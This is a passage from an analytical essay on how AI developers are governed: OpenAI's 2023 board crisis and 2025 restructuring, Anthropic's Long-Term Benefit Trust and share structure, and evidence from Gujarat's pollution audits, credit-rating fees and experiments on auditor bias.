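Two breakdowns are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, especially since one came after twenty years without open conflict. Fried and Reiter's definition also leaves out the long-lived successes. They exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because the bodies that control them need profits to fund their charitable work, and Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors in the relevant sense. These exclusions are reasonable because none of the companies has the same conflict between mission and profit, but they leave almost nothing to compare OpenAI with.

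Fried and Reiter doubt that either breakdown would have happened under ordinary directors answerable to investors. That is probably right, because such directors would hardly have taken Microsoft by surprise. But they might also have kept Altman whatever the evidence against him, so avoiding the crisis would have been an improvement only if he should have stayed.

A rival explanation is that the board had too little power in practice. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Altman returned because of Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce. It calls both "superstakeholders", meaning stakeholders with a large share in a startup's future profits. OpenAI had limited its shareholders' power, but it still depended on Microsoft's resources and on staff whom it paid partly in equity. Even if Toner and McCauley had owned shares, the staff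 could still have left for Microsoft. Ben & Jerry's directors had a similar weakness, because they could object to a licence, but Unilever could give the whole business to the licensee.

Poor preparation also contributed. Toner testified that the board did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, pull their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or any other investor (Lopatto, 2026). Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of Altman's lack of candour, though he was hardly neutral, since Microsoft had billions of dollars at risk. Sutskever testified that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that he took much of his information from Murati without checking it. He also said he kept the document from Altman because he feared Altman would end the discussions, so there was some reason for secrecy.

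A stake might have made the directors more careful. In the toy model, a director who would lose money if the company collapsed has a reason to plan for a staff revolt. But Sutskever had such a stake and still helped to organise the dismissal, and he has said under oath that he was not worried about losing his equity. The three outsiders acted without any financial reward, which counts against the view that overseers with no stake will be idle. The evidence points more to weak practical power and poor preparation than to the lack of a stake, although one episode cannot fully separate these explanations.

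How far the board defeated its own purpose is also uncertain. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that overall safety seems to have suffered because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and leading researchers left. The directors clearly failed to remove someone they did not trust. But we can only guess whether OpenAI became less safe than if they had done nothing, since some of those researchers might have left anyway.

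### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. But the restructuring needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has large operations. They insisted that the nonprofit keep control.

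Under the final plan, announced on 28 October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, with no profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company. Microsoft has 27%, and other investors and current and former employees have the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation.

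The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation then picks the replacements. It can also veto changes to the company's stated public benefit, as well as some major transactions.

The attorneys general set further conditions on safety:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
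- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission. But outsiders may find neglect hard to detect, because the committee's full powers are not public. For example, they cannot easily judge what part the committee should have played when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

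These conditions strengthen the board's legal position, which was already strong in 2023. But engineers can still leave for a rival, and Fried and Reiter expect that risk to deter the Foundation from blocking projects. The committee's power to halt a release may still be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman was, since employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over the loss of a popular leader.

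The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. After the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Danish firms that Hansmann and Thomsen studied did best with one or two shared directors. If OpenAI's Foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board they also sit on. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board, so its members may feel some loyalty to him whether or not they own shares.

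Musk had asked the court to award the nonprofit $150 billion in damages and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, which left the new structure in place. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI might still ask the attorneys general to loosen their conditions if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Is the Foundation disinterested?

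The Foundation is not a disinterested overseer by the definition used here, because it owns about a quarter of the company it controls. Reuters reported in May 2026 that OpenAI might go public at a $1 trillion valuation. At that price, a 26% holding would be worth $260 billion, and a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $26 billion. The warrant adds to the temptation to put valuation ahead of safety, since it pays off if the valuation rises far enough but does not make the Foundation bear any of the harm to outsiders.

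The Foundation's directors cannot spend its endowment on themselves, but they decide which causes receive the money. Fried and Reiter think this could make them less willing to sacrifice profit, even if they gain nothing personally. A director who hopes to fund medical research with OpenAI's profits may sincerely believe that delaying a release would also lead to deaths. The rule that only the mission counts on safety matters does not exclude this reasoning, because a director could regard those grants as part of benefiting humanity.

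The Foundation could reduce the conflict without giving up control. Under the company's charter, it needs to keep only one share of a special class, Class N, to hold a majority of the votes in elections of directors. In principle it could gradually sell its other shares and invest the money elsewhere, though it would miss any later rise in OpenAI's value. Its Class N share would then work much like a golden share, but with the power to choose the whole board.

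## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own none of its shares, choose most of its board. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar power over OpenAI's board but also owns about a quarter of the company, so Anthropic's Trust is closer to a disinterested overseer.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said it did not think this was enough. The law allows directors to consider the public's interests, but shareholders would still elect the directors and could replace those whose caution cost too much. The trust lets people with no financial stake in the company appoint most of the directors.

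### Five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the American public, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
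| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | The same as Class A |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the rest of the board | None |
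| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes T, F and E all carry votes without any claim on profits. Most of the people behind them have a stake through other shares, and only the trustees have none. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A safety decision that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost each founder about $2 billion. Anthropic also pays employees partly in equity.

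The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which at the offering price would leave each with about $4 billion. Giving away this equity would not reduce their control. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the Class F share votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities that gave him irrevocable proxies, according to contracts attached to the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

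The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect in a typical year. The trust would keep its own share, which has no expiry date.

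Investors have often done well without much control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because the strongest companies find it easiest to get investors to accept less control. The founders who control these companies also tend to own a lot of shares, so Ritter's figures are poor evidence about trustees who own none.

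### The November 2026 share offering

The offering went ahead on schedule on 18 November, when Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each. Trading began the next day. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Existing holders sold about 24 million of the shares and Anthropic sold the rest.

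CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* put the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that by the time the sale closed on 20 November, the banks running it had bought another 147 million shares under an option. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees. Anthropic also sold some shares privately at the same time.

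The buyers got roughly 6% of the company and very little influence. Anthropic warned them in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended version in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. On the first day of trading, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described 50.1% of the votes for the founders and a board majority for the trust.

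### The trustees and their powers

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as most Danish foundation boards do. In October 2026 they filled four of the trust's five seats:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

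The trustees have changed quickly. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the trust, but by October he was no longer a trustee.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. That would allow a fixed fee but rule out payment in shares. Index funds will buy Anthropic's shares after the listing, so a trustee with an ordinary pension may then own a tiny part of the company, though this would be trivial compared with a founder's $20 billion.

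Too little effort is a bigger worry than bias. All four trustees have other posts, and none gains financially by looking hard for problems. They have reputations to protect, and Fama and Jensen's argument about reputation may hold better for a trustee in the public eye than for an obscure foundation director. But trustees can protect their reputations by avoiding visible failures, and outsiders may never hear about a hazard the trustees missed.

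*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors and give advice. The directors supervise the managers, who decide how to train and release models. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust does this through the directors it appoints, but then its power depends on those directors' willingness to act.

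The trustees get some information before important decisions. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic must notify them of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. It also consults them on changes to its safety policy, and before releasing a model it sends them reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Company staff write these reports, so the trustees see the risks largely as the company describes them.

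### The nominating committee and the employees' vote

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. But the trust can fill only three seats entirely on its own authority, one short of a majority, because its fourth seat is for a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

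Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, which reviews the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, so the rules allow Amodei to serve on the committee.

Employees have some qualifications for the role, since they understand the technology better than most trustees and may know whether a nominee is any good. But an employee with shares has a financial reason to reject a director who would delay profitable products. If the trustees tried to replace the designated director with someone more willing to confront Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the staff might side with him, as OpenAI's staff did with their chief executive in 2023.

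The check applies to one seat, and the committee does not have to use it. It still matters because dismissing a chief executive requires a majority of the board. If the other three directors stayed loyal to the chief executive, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree to the dismissal.

### Who can end the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic allowed shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. Anthropic called this a failsafe and justified it by saying the trust was an experiment. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more would be at stake.

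Press coverage has put the threshold for overriding the trust at 85% of voting power. That figure fits an older version of Anthropic's charter, which included several ways to override the trust. Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a general threshold that rose from 75% to 85% in November 2024, and another route that depended partly on 75% of the founders' voting shares.

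Anthropic has since rewritten the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) examined the version in force in early October 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement and large majorities of several share classes. The writer concluded that any power to end the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was private until Anthropic published it with its filing on 26 October.

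So 85% may no longer be the rule. It is still worth working through, because the founders' new votes would change what such a threshold means. Suppose first that the Class F share counts towards the total:

- All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes, so investors cannot reach 85% without the founders.
- The founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.
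- They own at least 9% of the Class A shares themselves, so they need about two thirds of the votes held by everyone else.
- Holders of a little over 30% of the Class A shares could block the founders and save the trust.

If the founders could not reach a majority, the Class F share would vote in the same proportions as Class A, and 85% of the Class A votes would be enough.

The Class F share might not count, since it votes only on matters put to shareholders generally, and ending the trust may not be one of them. The threshold would then be 85% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could in theory reach that threshold against the founders' wishes, but they would need about 94% of the shares the founders do not own. This is close to impossible because many small shareholders never vote.

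In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. That would give outside investors even less say than an 85% rule would.

The case for a removal power follows from Fried and Reiter's argument that, without one, nobody could replace trustees who choose their own successors. A removal power may also make it easier to raise money, since investors know the trustees cannot ruin the company unopposed.

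Critics reply that shareholders are most likely to use the power when the trustees are doing their job, such as when they hold back a profitable model that they think is dangerous. A high threshold reduces this risk because a few angry investors can't meet it alone. But the argument for removal depends on investors making the decision. If the Class F share counts, investors can't use the power without the founders, two of whom run the company. The trustees would then have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the managers they are supposed to check.

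Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone else. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would return the company to the arrangement it considered inadequate in 2023, in which the law lets directors protect the public but no independent body chooses them.

### What the trust has done

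Most of the trust's known actions are appointments to Anthropic's board. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and then, on 14 April, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

Critics thought the trust was slow to appoint directors. It had apparently been entitled to choose a majority of the board since November 2024, but its appointees did not hold four of the seven seats until Narasimhan joined. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps left in May, and the seat was still empty in late October.

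The vacancy left the board with three directors appointed by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive broke ties. By leaving the seat empty, the trust therefore gave up part of its power for several months. It had the right to appoint a majority, but Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly. Directors do not always vote according to who appointed them, and nothing suggests that such a split occurred.

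The trustees have reportedly also advised Anthropic on the limited release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. The trust exists to influence this sort of decision, because holding back a model reduces revenue and mainly protects outsiders. The effect of the advice is hard to judge, since the managers might have limited the release anyway. The trust contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its mission.

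As far as the public knows, the trust has never removed a director or forced the company to abandon a plan. The trustees and managers may have agreed on everything important or settled their differences in private, or the trustees may have been too passive. It would take an open disagreement to tell these explanations apart.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

In its filing, Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four are strong on policy and institutions but less so on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but he left in 2024 for a government post.

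The board has the same gap on its safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan, whose background is in medicine, and Liddell, whose background is in finance and government. Neither has worked as an AI researcher, though both know how large organisations handle risk, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing products before release.

One defence is that trustees need to be good judges of people, since their main task is to choose directors. Bernanke does not need to know how to train a model in order to judge whether a candidate would stand up to a chief executive. This defence is reasonable for appointments but weaker for advice on a particular model. In Weiss's terms, the trust has low conflict costs and possibly high competence costs, especially where the danger is technical.

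Some critics have proposed that the trust hire its own technical staff, who would hold no Anthropic equity and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. This would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. The staff would bring technical expertise, and they could look for problems full-time while the trustees were busy with their other jobs.

Critics have also suggested that Dario Amodei promise not to manoeuvre against the board or the trust if they try to remove him, and that employees promise not to help undermine them. Such promises would be hard to enforce, but they address what went wrong at OpenAI in 2023.

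Anthropic's trustees could face similar financial pressure. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so delaying a product might lose Anthropic investment as well as sales. The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The trustees have no shares to lose by slowing that work, but they would have to find directors willing to put the company's future at risk.

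Anthropic has more room to refuse than OpenAI had in 2023. It depends on several large partners instead of one, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash before the share offering. That cash and the proceeds of the offering would together cover about a quarter of its computing commitments.

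## Auditors and rating agencies paid by those they judge

Anthropic's trustees own no part of the company they oversee. Many outside checkers are in a weaker position, because the company they check hires and pays them and can replace them the next year. Listed companies pay their auditors, and borrowers pay the agencies that grade their debt. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the people who measured their pollution, and a field experiment has shown how much this distorted the measurements.

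### Gujarat's old audit system

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring outside audits of polluting plants, on top of the state regulator's own inspections, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie is a research funder that supported the later experiment.)

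Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney smoke, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, because an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about $800. Auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

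In the toy model's terms, these auditors had a large gain *g* from a clean report, because it helped them win the next contract, and almost no reward *r* for an accurate one.

### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants and not others. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 of these at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in five ways:

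- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditors.
- The fee was a flat $900 or so, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
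- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. This let the researchers compare how honestly auditors reported in the two groups. The table gives the results for all pollutants together and for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney smoke). "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

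| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while the colleges found that 59% of them exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the auditors' particulate readings still clustered there more than accurate readings would have.

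The result does not seem to come from better auditors signing up for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. A stricter comparison of each firm's readings with the colleges' shows a difference in the same direction, but it is less certain because it uses far fewer readings.

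About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). This estimate excludes plants that were also in a separate trial of extra government inspections. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

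Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This was probably because the regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but rarely when it was only slightly over. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest report. How plants responded to accurate audits depended on what the regulator was likely to do with the results.

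### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a central pool. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. A central pool would do little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

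The higher fee probably had little effect by itself. The researchers estimated that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor roughly $520 more per plant, while the new fee was only about $420 above the old average. An auditor who cared only about money would have done better to take the extra fee and keep inventing readings, unless someone was likely to check.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. The pollution levels auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

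The repeat measurements resemble Rahman's scheme, in which an employer secretly plants faults to see whether the monitor reports them. Nobody had to plant anything in Gujarat, because pollution varies enough that an auditor can't guess the right number without measuring it. In the toy model's terms, random assignment and the flat fee removed most of *g*, and the repeat measurements and bonus supplied *r*. Paying AI evaluators from a common pool, or fixing the fees of licensed AI verifiers by law, would address *g* but wouldn't supply *r*.

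Gujarat adopted only part of the package. From 2015, plants paid a fixed price and the regulator's software assigned auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment. But 3ie reported that the repeat measurements had not started by 2019. Officials checked the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone back to the plants. This cheaper version leaves room for secret payments, and the experiment did not test it.

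India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. They require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the projects they audit, but leave audit fees to later guidelines.

Random assignment can also make auditors less competent, because it sends them to companies they don't know. A pollution auditor can measure an unfamiliar plant in a day, but a financial auditor needs much longer to learn a company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. Testing an AI developer's models is probably more like auditing books, since an evaluator has to learn the developer's systems first.

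### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. A better grade usually means a lower interest rate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two best-known American agencies, once charged investors for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies graded the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

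Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the period when Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not as a natural experiment. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. If bonds in general had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too.

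In an earlier summary, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) reported that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

One agency changing its fees once is limited evidence, and other changes at S&P that year could explain the higher ratings. That is less likely because S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or were of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better grade.

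But higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at whether ratings predicted defaults. It finds that after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative.

Both findings could be right. Issuers' fees may have paid for more analysts, and a company that pays for a rating may share more of its figures, but a well-informed agency can still rate a good customer too generously. Better information alone should have lowered some ratings and raised others, unless S&P had previously given companies lower ratings because it lacked information about them.

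The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It points out that securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the grades were right. If an agency raised every grade by one step, the order would stay the same, but investors would be taking more risk than they thought.

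### When reputation keeps a paid rater honest

S&P's shift was small compared with the false reports in Gujarat. Defenders of paid raters would say that reputation explains the difference, because investors will stop trusting an agency that sells good grades, and issuers will then stop paying for its ratings.

Suppose a lenient rating brings an agency extra business worth *F*, but with probability *q* investors find out and the agency loses future profits worth *V*. As a rough rule, concern for its reputation should keep the agency honest if *q* × *V* is greater than *F*. If *V* is $50 million and *F* is $1 million, the chance of discovery must be above 2%. If a large client raises *F* to $5 million, it must be above 10%. Reputation is therefore the strongest check where mistakes come to light soon and no single client brings in much of the business.

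The condition also assumes that a rater known to be lenient loses customers. In Gujarat the customers were the plants being audited, and a plant with something to hide would look for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for dishonesty could bring an auditor more business.

Some auditors in Gujarat did good work despite being paid by the firms they audited. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found signs that these auditors earned more, though the estimates were imprecise, and that their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers think reputation "can be built and spent", in that a good auditor can use a trusted name to protect selected clients from the regulator's attention.

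Issuers pay rating agencies, but investors have to believe the ratings. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that reports need a regulator to stay reliable even in very concentrated markets like this one, where a few large firms each have a valuable reputation to protect. They cite work by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had the knowledge to issue better ratings.

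Concern for their reputation also seems to restrain agencies less when the fees are large. A study summarised by the Review of Finance compared ratings across different kinds of debt and found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever kind earned them the most at the time. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, as from corporate bonds. By 2009 this had reversed.

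Long relationships between agencies and the companies they rate can also bias ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The effect was larger among companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate what they told it.

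A rating agency can still have a conflict of interest when investors pay it instead of issuers. Some investors, such as those who must hold more capital against riskier bonds, want high ratings on bonds that pay high returns. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. The paper is a draft and covers only one agency, but its finding fits the general point that whoever pays for a rating may not want an accurate one.

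### Bias without dishonesty

The threat of penalties or a damaged reputation deters people who know they are misreporting, as an auditor who invents a pollution reading presumably does. But much of an auditor's work is judgement, such as deciding what a brand name is worth, and an auditor can favour the client in such judgements without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

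Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Nobody paid them for either answer, and they never met a client. The auditors also put their own values on the disputed items, but the two groups' values did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

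The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same file about a company for sale. The advisers advised their clients on the price. Each adviser then wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million.

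The advisers had apparently come to believe their own side's case. In their private estimates, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Those estimates should have been close together if the advisers had merely been saying what their clients wanted to hear.

Some advisers received a fixed $9, some a share of their client's result, and some a small fee with the hope of more if the client was pleased. Their private estimates were biased in all three groups, with no significant difference between the groups. Each group had fewer than 20 advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money, but it does show that a fixed fee did not make people impartial.

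In the third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The bias appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The advisers also underestimated how far their estimates were from the experts'. In the second experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

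These advisers had argued for one side minutes earlier, which auditors are not supposed to do, and none of them risked prosecution or a ruined career. Moore and colleagues accept that the lack of any threat of punishment is a serious limitation. But they doubt such a threat would change much, because a penalty is distant and uncertain while the client is close at hand, and because people can't correct a bias they don't notice. They conclude that the only reliable cure may be to end auditors' allegiance to their clients.

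The toy model treats an overseer with no stake (*g* = 0) as unbiased, but here people on a fixed fee still leaned towards whoever they were working for. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI developer might do the same, whoever pays for the evaluation. Gujarat's reform addressed this bias too, since auditors no longer owed their appointment to the plant, but it mostly stopped people from making up numbers. It is unclear whether it would also correct honest errors of judgement.

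### Disclosure as a remedy

A simpler remedy is to keep the conflict but make the overseer disclose it, so that readers can allow for it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that disclosure would have achieved little there, because everyone already knew who paid the auditors. The regulator allowed for the conflict by largely ignoring the reports. It could guess that many plants were dirtier than reported, but because auditors put 93% of plants within the limit, it could not tell from the reports which ones.

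The credit-rating evidence is less one-sided. It was public knowledge that issuers paid for ratings, yet S&P's higher ratings still brought lower interest rates. Investors may have failed to correct fully for inflated ratings, or the ratings may have become more accurate, leaving less to correct. Mählmann found that investors demanded a higher return on bonds from companies with long relationships with their rating agency than on other bonds with the same rating. Professional investors can evidently make some allowance for conflicts of interest when they know what to look for.

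Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's results show a problem with disclosure, although they did not test it. The advisers in their study admitted that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. A reader who relied on an adviser's own account of the bias would not correct for it enough.

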